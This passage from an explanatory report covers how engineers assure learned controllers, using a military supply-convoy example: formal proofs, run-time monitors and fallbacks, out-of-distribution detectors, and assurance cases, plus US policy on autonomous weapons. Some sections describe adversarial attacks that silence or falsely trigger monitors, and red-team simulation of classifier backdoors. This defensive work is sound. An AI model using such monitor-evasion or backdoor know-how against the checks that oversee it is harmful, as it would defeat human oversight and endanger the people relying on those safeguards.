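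| Time (s) | Distance left (m) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0–42.0 | 11.5–12.0 |
| 1 | 29.2–32.0 | 8.5–9.6 |
| 2 | 20.8–25.0 | 5.5–7.2 |
| 3 | 14.8–21.0 | 2.5–4.8 |
| 4 | 11.2–20.0 | 0–2.4 |
| 5 | 10.0–20.0 | 0 |

The truck always stops at least 10 metres short. A simulation would show this for one starting point, while the reachable set covers all of them.

The method can fail to prove things that are true. If the verifier could guarantee only 1.7 m/s² of braking, it would calculate a stopping distance of 12²/(2 × 1.7), or 42.4 metres, and could not rule out a collision, even if the network always brakes harder than that. Splitting the starting range into smaller pieces tightens the bounds but multiplies the computation needed.

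### Barrier functions

A barrier function measures how much safety margin is left, and the proof shows that the margin can't fall below zero. If the truck can slow by up to 3 m/s², its distance to the roadblock is *d* and its speed is *v*, a suitable function is

*h* = *d* − *v*²/6

This is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. At 40 metres and 12 metres per second, *h* is 40 − 24 = 16 metres. When the truck slows at a rate *a*, *h* changes at the rate *v*(*a*/3 − 1). Full braking makes this rate zero, so a truck that brakes fully before *h* reaches zero never hits the roadblock.

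A safety filter can step in more gradually by letting *h* shrink only in proportion to what is left. If *h* may fall by at most half its value per second, the truck must brake at a rate of at least

*a* ≥ 3 × (1 − *h*/(2*v*))

At 12 metres per second, the filter requires no braking when *h* is 24 metres or more, 1 m/s² when *h* is 16 metres, and the full 3 m/s² when *h* is zero. It overrides the learned controller only when the controller brakes less than required. The proof doesn't involve the network, so it holds for a network of any size.

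It does depend on the brakes and on the measured distance. If a wet road limits braking to 2 m/s², stopping from 12 metres per second takes 36 metres instead of 24, so a truck that waits to brake until *h* is zero will be 12 metres short. If the camera first reports the roadblock at 20 metres, *h* is already −4, and the truck hits the roadblock at 4.9 metres per second even if it brakes at the full 3 m/s².

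### From ACAS Xu to controllers in motion

The best-known early proofs concern ACAS Xu, a system that computes how uncrewed aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Engineers trained 45 small networks to replace its very large table of advice. In 2017 Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, a tool to prove facts about these networks, such as that they never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. The networks became a standard test problem, which the best tools now solve completely.

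Such a proof covers a single piece of advice and doesn't show that an aircraft following a series of them stays safe. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools did on 12 problems in which a network controls a moving system. The table gives the time in seconds that each tool took to prove that the controller met its specification.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
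|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another that brakes | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Drone reaching and holding a height | 33 | 3,466 | not proved | no result |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 412 | 135 | not proved | no result |
| Same robot task, robust training | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |
| Spacecraft docking | not proved | no result | not proved | no result |

The car problem is the most similar to the convoy. The car in front suddenly slows, and the one behind must stay at least 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel away from it. All four tools proved that it does, but only for the first five seconds and only if the network receives the true distance. The two robot rows show that training can make a controller much easier to verify, in CORA's case by a factor of about 180.

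None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons or more than 12 inputs. The problems were the same as in 2025, and the tools solved essentially the same ones. Results also depend on how the tool models the controller. In a pendulum problem, three tools proved that a controller works when it updates 20 times a second. The fourth modeled the updates as continuous and found that the controller fails.

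Verification results for VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend, depend heavily on the specification. In one scenario, the pilot's aircraft is about 130 feet above another and descending towards its altitude. The specification requires the two aircraft to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for the next ten seconds. With a pilot who always responded in the least helpful way the advice allowed, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the system meets this requirement at an initial descent rate of 19.5 feet per second, and found violations at 22.5, 25.5 and 28.5.

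No advice from the network could have prevented the violation at 28.5, because the gap can shrink to 93 feet after two seconds even if the pilot pulls up as hard as the model permits. The aircraft are also still 23 seconds away from meeting horizontally at that point. Sasaki and colleagues define a near-collision as less than 100 feet vertically and less than 500 feet horizontally, but the specification checks only the vertical distance.

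### No formula for a blocked road

"The truck stops before the roadblock" is easy to specify, because it means that *d* stays above zero. But nobody has written a formula over the 150,528 values in a photograph that is true exactly when the road is blocked. If such a formula existed, the convoy could use it in place of the classifier.

As the National Academies put it, training data serve in practice as the specification for a learned component. If the training photographs contain no painted tarpaulins, that specification doesn't define what the classifier should do with one.

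Engineers can work around this gap by making an assumption. For example, they can prove that if the classifier reports every roadblock by the time the truck is 30 metres away, a truck travelling at 12 metres per second and reacting within half a second will stop in time. The proof is sound, since the truck needs 6 metres to react and 24 to brake. But the assumption is based on tests with roadblocks the owner thought of. An opponent who disguises a roadblock makes the assumption false without changing the controller, so the proof no longer guarantees that the truck will stop in time.

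The convoy's owner can reduce this dependence by assuming a shorter detection distance. If tests support detection only within 20 metres, the same calculation limits the truck to about 9.6 metres per second. But driving more slowly doesn't help against a disguise that prevents detection at every distance.

### What cheaper proofs change

AI has made some proofs much easier to produce. Huiberts reports that Lean, the proof-checking language, confirmed the AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in November 2026. For the convoy, an AI model could search for barrier functions for complicated vehicles, or write a proof that the emergency-braking software does what its designers intended, and a checker would catch any mistake in the argument. AI could also connect research on formalising neural networks with the mainstream tools for verifying them, which have so far developed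 separately, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025).

"Blocked road" has no exact definition, unlike the Hirsch conjecture, whose exact statement mathematicians had agreed on for decades. If writing and validating a specification takes 70 days and proving it takes 30, eliminating the proof time would cut the total only from 100 days to 70.

Proofs that are easy to produce can still improve specifications indirectly. An owner could ask an AI model to prove that no controller can meet a draft specification, or to find what else follows from the draft. The first request would have exposed the impossible VerticalCAS case. A person still has to read the statement being proved and decide whether it is what the owner needs. For example, "The truck never enters a segment labelled blocked" is easy to prove for a system that labels every segment clear,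 and Lean would accept the proof.

### Run-time assurance

If nobody can prove that a learned controller is safe, engineers can add a monitor that hands control to a simpler, trusted fallback when the system is about to break a limit. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) describe the standard design, called Simplex, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. In the convoy, the learned controller would drive, the monitor would calculate *h*, and the fallback would brake. The owner then has to verify only the monitor and the fallback, which are both small.

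Sometimes the fallback is too complex to verify in advance. Mehmood and colleagues proved that checks during operation can replace that verification. Before the truck carries out a new command, the monitor checks that a safe escape plan would still exist afterwards. If it can't confirm one, the truck follows the last plan that passed the check. In a simulation, this protection kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

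A fallback is useful only if it is still possible when the monitor raises an alarm. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a planner that always keeps an escape route open. In a simulated landing, a drone using this planner could abort and fly into open space when its vision failed. Under the same approach, the convoy would enter a narrow cutting only if the trucks could get out without the camera. The simulation used a perfect monitor, which no real convoy has.

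### Flight tests on the X-62A

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter of this kind on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet. A full switch to the fallback can be abrupt, so their filter blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level turn of 180 degrees. It simulates the manoeuvre from the current position and takes *h* as the smallest safety margin along the way. The backup's share of the command is

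*λ* = e^(−*βh*)

where *β* sets how sharply control shifts. With *β* = 0.1 per metre in the truck example, the fallback would have 5 percent of the control at a margin of 30 metres, 37 percent at 10 metres, and all of it at zero.

In September 2024, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration in 14 tests over five flights. The filter kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and inside its permitted airspace. Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 tests, although the acceleration sometimes exceeded its limit by a fraction of a *g*. They attribute these overshoots to their simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands. The safety proof relies on the same model.

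By the earlier trial formula, 14 successes would rule out only failure rates above 19 percent, even if the tests had been a random sample. The tests also relied on accurate readings of altitude and position. If an opponent falsifies the position signal, a filter that keeps an aircraft inside a boundary will enforce that boundary in the wrong place.

There is less evidence from tests with AI at the controls. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports a simulation of the X-62A in which a related filter supervised a neural network. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a real flight with such a network. The precautions for that flight include daylight, scenarios planned in advance and a safety pilot ready to take over, and a supply convoy on a contested road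 may have none of these.

In April 2026, AI agents used live infrared data to steer the X-62A towards airborne targets, making 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School*. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that testers in a parallel programme tried improved rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. The Air Force account gives no figures on how often the rules had to intervene, which an owner would need to judge them.

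### When the radio link fails

For a car in traffic, the usual fallback is a minimal risk condition, such as standing still on the hard shoulder. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that the manoeuvre to reach it can itself cause a collision when other road users don't follow the rules. The convoy's opponent won't follow those rules, and may want a truck to stop.

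According to *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018), a drone that loses its communication link typically falls back to returning home, hovering or landing, and an attacker can cut the link to make it land and then take its cargo. Returning home needs a working GPS signal, which the same attacker may jam.

The right choice for the convoy depends on why the link failed. Suppose stopping carries a 1 percent risk of losing the convoy if the radio is merely faulty, but 20 percent if the opponent is jamming it before an ambush. Continuing along an approved route carries a 4 percent risk either way. If *q* is the probability of an ambush, stopping is safer only when

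0.01(1 − *q*) + 0.20*q* < 0.04

which means *q* below about 16 percent. On a quiet road far from the front, the convoy should stop and repair the radio. Near the contested bridge it should keep moving. The owner therefore needs a separate rule for each stretch of road.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor that relies on *h* works only while the measured distance is correct. Some designs therefore add a detector that raises an alarm when something looks abnormal. In *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), such an alarm immediately transfers control to a verified fallback. For the convoy's camera, the detector would have to recognise out-of-distribution inputs, meaning photographs unlike those the classifier learned from.

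Most detectors of unfamiliar inputs use the classifier itself. Some flag a photograph when the classifier's confidence in its label is low, others when its internal representation of the photograph is far from those of the training photographs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither sign shows whether an input is unfamiliar, because a classifier learns only what separates its own labels. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to separate cats from dogs, so it represented them similarly, and a distance-based detector scored an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Larger models, ensembles and training with examples of unfamiliar images did not remove the underlying problem.

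Results on standard benchmarks look better than this but still include many errors. These benchmarks separate "near" cases, such as new kinds of object that resemble familiar ones, from "far" cases, such as handwritten digits shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles (*Towards Open World Detection*, 2025). *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) reports results for one component of its full method, a score that takes the median over noisy copies of each image. With the threshold set so that one of the two error rates (missed unfamiliar images or false alarms) was 5 percent, the other averaged 54 percent across six collections of unfamiliar images.

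Detecting trouble while a system is moving also takes time, and a truck moving at 12 metres per second covers half its stopping distance in one second. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated moon lander. Corrupted sensor readings were easy to detect, but delayed readings and changes in how the craft responded to commands were harder to assess. The detector that did best on changes in the craft's physical behaviour involved a trade-off between accuracy and speed.

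An owner might instead estimate the classifier's accuracy on a whole week of unlabelled photographs. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ten ways of doing this on 29 datasets and finds that they work for some changes, such as artificial blur and noise, but not for every complex real-world change.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is difficult partly for theoretical reasons. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that no method of training a detector on familiar examples alone works in every case, however much data it gets, even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Any finite set of familiar examples is consistent with countless boundaries between the two. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) contains related impossibility theorems.

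Detection becomes possible if every unfamiliar input differs from all familiar ones by at least some fixed distance. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that benchmarks may have favourable properties like this, which would explain why detectors do reasonably well on them. The convoy's opponent tries to remove that distance by making a blocked road look as much like an open one as possible.

### Why most alarms are false

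Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when hazards are rare. Suppose one frame in 1,000 from the truck's camera shows a hazard, and the detector catches 95 percent of hazards and wrongly flags 5 percent of ordinary frames. Of 100,000 frames, 100 show a hazard and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary frames. The share of alarms that are right is

95 / (95 + 4,995) = 1.9 percent

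At one frame per second, a six-hour trip produces about 1,080 false alarms, or one every 20 seconds, which is too often for the truck to stop at each one. For half of the alarms to be right, a detector that catches 95 percent of the hazards could wrongly flag only about one ordinary frame in 1,050.

The owner could require three flagged frames in a row. If errors were independent between frames and each hazard appeared in all three frames, the detector would still catch 86 percent of hazards, and 87 percent of its alarms would be right. But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so a puddle wrongly flagged in one frame will probably be flagged in the next two. Waiting for the third frame also adds two seconds, during which the truck travels 24 metres, its entire stopping distance.

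### Alarms that the opponent chooses

An opponent can make a dangerous scene look familiar to a detector, so that no alarm sounds, or make a harmless scene look unfamiliar, so that the fallback takes over. Stoica and colleagues found that two earlier detectors resist one of these attacks but not the other. Their method, ROSS, adds random noise to copies of an image and measures how much the detector's score varies between them. Scores for unfamiliar images tend to vary more. ROSS resisted both attacks and beat earlier methods by up to 40 percentage points of AUROC. With 25 copies per photograph, the convoy's computer would need 50 seconds to check all 20 segments.

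Robust detectors still perform much worse under attack. *RODEO* (2025) reports that its detector's average AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.874 to 0.693 under the strongest attack. A small worked example in *HALO* (2025) suggests that adversarially training the classifier leaves the detector vulnerable unless training also includes attacks on unfamiliar images.

All these defences address small changes to pixels, but the opponent can trigger an alarm without them, for example by piling brightly painted barrels beside the road. The pile is unfamiliar, so a detector that flags it is working correctly. The better the detector, the more reliably the opponent can stop the convoy at a chosen spot. The crew may also switch the detector off after repeated alarms about harmless objects.

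The owner can make this less rewarding by choosing a fallback that doesn't stop the trucks where the alarm goes off. Suppose the trucks respond to an alarm by driving on slowly, under the braking filter, to one of three stopping places picked at random. An opponent who can ambush only one place then has a one in three chance of choosing the right one, instead of knowing where the trucks will stop. This protects the convoy only if the road to all three places is passable, which the camera may be unable to confirm.

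### Specifications and monitors that withstand an opponent

Researchers need specifications for perception that a computer can check. A partial specification could define a passable road by its shape instead of its appearance. For example, it could require a continuous strip 3 metres wide with no step higher than 30 centimetres, as measured by a laser scanner. A computer can check that rule, and a disguise that changes only colours can't affect it. The rule would miss mines, deep water and weak bridges, and an opponent could attack the scanner, so the owner would need several such rules and evidence of how often they all fail together.

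Large general-purpose models are even harder to verify. The National Academies consider it infeasible to scale existing verification methods to give meaningful safety guarantees for them. If the convoy used one to read road reports, a monitor would have to judge each of its outputs.

Monitors need stated limits on how often an opponent can silence them or trigger false alarms. Current benchmarks mostly measure accuracy on fixed collections of images. In *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) note that many suitable engineering methods are proven in cars, factories and energy systems but still need validation under attack. They propose adversarial testing by 2027, an open robustness benchmark by 2029 and trials under realistic operating conditions by 2030. The institute offers to do part of this work, so it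 has an interest in the programme, but the order makes sense because a capable red team should test a monitor before a convoy depends on it.

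## Combining the evidence and deciding whether to deploy

By now the convoy's owner may have prediction sets for the classifier, a worst-case time for the route, a proof for the brakes and a monitor with a fallback. Each limits a single kind of failure, but the decision to deploy concerns the whole mission, and the combined limit is much weaker than the separate ones.

### Why separate guarantees do not add up

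Suppose each of the 20 prediction sets contains the true label with probability 95 percent. If errors are independent, all 20 sets are right with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, so at least one is wrong on 64 percent of missions. Without independence, that figure can be anywhere from 5 percent, if errors always occur in all 20 segments at once, to 100 percent, if every mission has exactly one error.

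The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances. An owner who wants all 20 sets to be right 95 percent of the time can therefore divide the allowed 5 percent error by 20, which requires 99.75 percent coverage on each segment. Assuming independence would lower this only to 99.74 percent. Setting the threshold at this error level requires at least 399 calibration photographs, and with exactly 399 the threshold equals the largest score.

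A guarantee for each segment also does not extend to the segments the planner selects. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 segments are blocked and the sets are wrong only for 500 of these, so overall coverage is 95 percent. If 6,000 of the 8,000 clear segments get the set {clear}, then 7.7 percent of the 6,500 segments marked {clear} are blocked. A route of six such segments has a 38 percent chance of including a blocked one if the errors are independent, compared with 26 percent at an error rate of 5 percent. A guarantee for all 20 segments together avoids this problem, because if every set is right, the sets on any chosen route are right too.

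Errors add up across components in the same way. If the sets are wrong on at most 5 percent of missions, the route runs late on at most 3 percent of the others, and the camera reports a roadblock too late on at most 1 percent, the owner can guarantee success on only 91 percent of missions. That guarantee requires all three figures to hold under the same conditions, and a new disguise could raise the first and third error rates at once.

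### Passing prediction sets to a planner

Conformal prediction can supply the uncertainty set for a robust planner. For travel times, the owner again calibrates on whole missions at the 5 percent error level, and scores each past mission by the largest delay beyond the predicted time on any segment. If the resulting threshold is *q* hours, the planner allows for every segment taking up to *q* hours longer than predicted, and looks for a route that still meets the six-hour limit.

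If the missions are exchangeable, all the new mission's delays are within *q* with probability at least 95 percent. When all the delays are within *q*, no route takes longer than its calculated worst case, including the one the planner picks.

Whether a route passes can depend on the shape of the set. The earlier route has six segments at 0.8 hours each. If *q* is 0.25 hours, the worst case is 4.8 + 6 × 0.25 = 6.3 hours, and the planner rejects the route. The owner could instead score each mission by its total delay over all 20 segments. If the threshold for that total is 1 hour, the worst case is 4.8 + 1 = 5.8 hours, and the route passes with the same 95 percent guarantee. The owner has to choose the shape before looking at the calibration data, or choose it using separate data.

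*Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (Johnstone and Cox, 2021) uses ellipsoids, which account for delays that tend to occur together. *Conformal Contextual Robust Optimization* (Patel, Rayan and Tewari, 2024) allows sets made of several separate regions. For example, a forecast may allow a storm in the north or in the south, and one ellipsoid around both would also include a storm everywhere. In tests on vehicle routing with weather forecasts, the tighter sets gave less conservative plans than simpler shapes while keeping the guarantee.

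In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann and colleagues (2023) put conformal regions around the predicted positions of pedestrians and had a simulated car plan around them. They divided the permitted error by the number of time steps, as the convoy's owner divides 5 percent by 20. Cleaveland and colleagues later reduced the resulting excess caution by calibrating on the errors of a whole trajectory at once. The guarantee assumes that pedestrians don't change their paths in response to the car. That assumption is false for the convoy, because its opponent watches the trucks and responds.

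### When no plan survives

Wide sets can leave the planner with no usable route. Suppose there are three separate routes of six segments each, all of them open, and the planner may use only segments with the set {clear}. If each segment has an independent 20 percent chance of getting both labels, the planner can use at least one route on 60 percent of missions. If the chance is 40 percent, this falls to 13 percent, and the convoy stays at the depot on most missions it could have driven safely.

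The owner should fix the coverage level before looking at the photographs, and also decide then what happens if no route passes. With standard conformal methods, lowering the coverage until a route appears breaks the guarantee, because the error level then depends on the photographs.

One option is to ask a person. In *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren et al., 2023), a robot acted alone when its prediction set contained a single action and asked for help when it contained several. The robot met the chosen success rate with 10 to 24 percent less human help than the comparison methods. The convoy can't ask for help while its radio is jammed.

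### What an assurance case contains

An assurance case, such as NASA's safety case, divides a top claim into smaller ones until each rests on a proof, a test result or an explicit assumption. Reviewers then look for defeaters, facts that would make a claim false or invalidate the step from one claim to the next.

For the convoy, the top claim might be that, on listed roads in listed weather, at most one mission in 50 sends the trucks onto a blocked segment. The table lists the main supporting claims, using figures from earlier sections.

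| Claim | Status | Basis | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 12 m/s, a truck stops for a roadblock reported 30 metres away | Proved | Braking calculation | Wet road |
| The route takes at most six hours if three teams cause delays | Proved | Robust optimization | A fourth team |
| The classifier misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary roadblocks | Tested | 2,995 trials without a failure | Trials unlike the mission |
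| Disguises fool the classifier at most 14 percent of the time | Tested | 20 red-team disguises, all recognised | A better disguise |
| The camera reports every recognised roadblock by 30 metres | Tested | Drives past staged roadblocks | Dust, glare or a bend |
| Nobody has tampered with the training data | Assumed | Access controls and supplier checks | A backdoor |
| The opponent has at most three teams | Assumed | Intelligence reports | Deception |

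Both proofs depend on claims lower in the table, about the camera and the number of teams.

The table also shows whether the tests are strong enough for the top claim. If a mission encounters two ordinary roadblocks, the classifier misses one on at most 0.2 percent of missions. The limit is 2 percent, which leaves 1.8 percent for disguises. Since a disguise may work 14 percent of the time, the evidence supports the top claim only if the opponent uses a disguised roadblock on at most about one mission in eight. To support the claim with a disguised roadblock on every mission, the red team would have to build 165 different disguises and the classifier would have to recognise them all. Even then, the claim would hold only if the opponent's disguises were no better than the red team's.

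The two test results each have 95 percent confidence, so the owner can be only 90 percent confident in both together. Assumptions are harder to include, because the owner has no trials from which to calculate confidence that, for example, nobody has tampered with the training data. Graydon and Holloway (2017) reviewed proposals for calculating confidence in a whole argument in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, and found that the techniques could give implausible results. The owner can add up the risks that tests have measured, but should list the assumptions separately rather than invent a probability for each.

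A poor assurance case can make a system more dangerous by reassuring people. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the engineers who had written its safety case assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and left more than 40 percent of the hazards open. The convoy's owner should appoint someone outside the project to search for defeaters and give that person the authority to stop deployment.

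Software updates create more work. Sofia and colleagues describe a "lifecycle paradox" in which armed forces buy platforms on a timescale of decades, while the AI models on them may need to change within days or hours. They call for continuous assurance and incremental certification. In the convoy's case, a new classifier would not affect the braking calculation, but the owner would have to repeat all three tests and check the new training data. Rerunning the test on stored photographs is quick, but rebuilding 20 roadblocks takes much longer. A red team should also look for disguises that fool the new model.

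### Mathematical guarantees first

People disagree about how strong such a case must be. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems in critical settings. Its approach has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof others can check. The proof may limit the probability of harm rather than rule harm out. The paper argues that tests cannot give this assurance because testers can't try every situation a capable system might meet or create.

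ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, set up its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme to develop this idea. Under the original plan, advanced AI would help experts build the world model and find a solution with a proof. A "gatekeeper" would then let the solution run only within the limits of the proof, with a fallback if the world stopped matching the model.

The main objection is that nobody can model the world well enough. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that a proof covers a model and not the physical world, and that strong guarantees about physical systems would require far more detailed data on those systems' starting conditions than anyone can collect.

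Supporters can reply that a model does not have to be exact if it includes everything the opponent might do, because the proof then holds whatever the opponent does. But a model that allows roadblocks on all 20 segments leaves no acceptable route, and one that allows only three depends on intelligence about the opponent. The approach is most convincing for the brakes, where the physics is simple, and least convincing for predicting a disguise.

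### Realistic tests and red teams

A second group gives the most weight to tests in which skilled people attack the complete system. DARPA's SABER exercises follow this approach, and the National Academies committee recommended red-teaming to the US Air Force.

The committee accepts that testing against every possible backdoor trigger is intractable, so it suggests simulating a backdoor that makes the model fail and checking whether the run-time monitor detects the failure. For the convoy, testers could train a copy of the classifier to label any road with a blue tarpaulin "clear", drive it past roadblocks that have one, and count how often the monitor raises an alarm. The owner can act on the result without knowing the real trigger, although a real backdoor might produce a failure that looks more normal.

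Advocates of guarantees object that the tests cover only the attacks the red team thinks of. In practice, engineers need both approaches, because tests support the assumptions behind the proofs, and a red team that knows what the engineers have proved can concentrate on those assumptions.

### Narrow use with human judgment

Others would limit what the system may decide. The *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asks Congress to require meaningful human oversight of any AI-enabled system involved in lethal force. It points out that Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate" human judgment without defining it, and that officials can rewrite the policy without a vote. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, goes further and argues that some military decisions must stay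 with humans "regardless of the merits" of AI decision-making, giving the launch of nuclear weapons as its first example.

The value of a human check depends on the time and information the reviewer has. Suppose an analyst with five minutes per photograph catches 90 percent of the roadblocks the classifier misses, while one with ten seconds catches 20 percent. Both would satisfy a rule that a human must approve each route. An owner who relies on human judgment should therefore test the analyst and the classifier together, at the speed of a real mission.

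### Rapid fielding

In the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, and he listed testing and certification among the areas where obstacles should be removed. The argument for speed is that opponents are fielding their own systems, that soldiers without comparable ones will die, and that a system improves fastest in use. A spokesperson for the military's counter-drone task force took the same view in October, rejecting "a slow-moving bureaucracy" in the face of a fast-moving threat (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

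The schedule reflects this view. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial capability. The command is to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters.

Speed also leaves less time to catch a mistake. Small Wars Journal (2026) recounts a writer named Baker's argument that old information led Maven, a US military targeting system, to target a school. Baker says the site had stopped being part of an Iranian military compound by 2016. He blames the people who failed to update a database and those who built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal. More accurate image recognition would not have corrected the old record. The convoy has the same weakness if its planner relies on last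 month's map of bridges.

### Restraint where nobody can foresee the effects

The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2021 position on autonomous weapons starts from the laws of war, which oblige the people who use a weapon to limit its effects. The committee recommends banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also recommends banning those that target people, both on ethical grounds and to protect civilians. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on targets, area, duration and situations of use, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene in time.

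In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic gave a narrower reason for refusing to drop its restriction on using its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. In a February 2026 statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such weapons may prove critical for national defence, but that today's leading AI models are not reliable enough to power them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability. Anthropic also refused to drop its restriction on mass surveillance of Americans, which Amodei considered incompatible with democratic values.

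The Pentagon insisted that it be free to use the model for any lawful purpose, and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, accepting the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A California court had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

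In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) traces part of the dispute to disagreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon and proposes updating the existing definitions.

### What US rules require

The main US policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*), although some types are exempt.

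When the current version of the directive appeared, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that it does not prohibit any particular weapon. Breaking Defense also reports that, as of 2019, no weapon had been required to go through the review. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, a law now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and to give the reasons for it and its expected duration.

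The directive requires the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, to judge whether weapons under that office's oversight have met standards for rigorous testing. The tests must reflect realistic conditions, including what an adversary might do. The original 2012 version already listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time. The standard is "sufficient confidence" that the probability and consequences of failures have been minimised, but it includes no number, so a program office still has to derive a tolerable failure rate and a number of trials.

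NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. Other guidance partly fills that gap, including DoD Manual 5000.101 (December 2024), which covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders faster adoption of AI and an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, followed by yearly reviews. The version described here took effect on 25 January 2023, so anyone who has to comply should check whether the Pentagon has replaced it. Senator Gallego warned in a letter against any revision that shortens testing or limits commanders' judgment.

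The memorandum also orders standard methods for testing and verifying AI in national security, due for White House review by 3 October, and a plan for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. It defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", while robustness includes performance outside the intended conditions. A program office can measure reliability with ordinary trials, but testing for robustness is open-ended until someone specifies how far outside the intended conditions the system must perform.

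Under another provision, suppliers must not be able to disable an AI system that the military depends on, or to change it materially without government approval. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) connects this to the Anthropic dispute. The rule protects a convoy if its supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's systems, tries to switch off the classifier on the road. It could also delay a repair when the supplier discovers a backdoor, unless the contract includes a fast approval process.

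Congress is considering firmer rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would write the directive's review process into law and require human supervision, a way to stop the system and records of how it selected targets. The chief tester would have to ensure that systems work against "adaptive adversaries", and the Pentagon would have to collect data on failures and near misses. Yet the Pentagon's budget request would cut the tester's office by two thirds. The House committee's version is less detailed and mainly tells the Pentagon to update its directive, according to the same article. Neither version had become law by early December 2026.

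Most of this would not apply to the convoy, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms. The directive could cover the same classifier if an armed drone used it to select targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security points out that autonomous weapons are only one military use of AI that can affect civilians. Supply-planning software that sends trucks through a crowded town is another, and its owner can't assume that a weapons policy will provide the missing tests.

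### Disagreements about facts and about values

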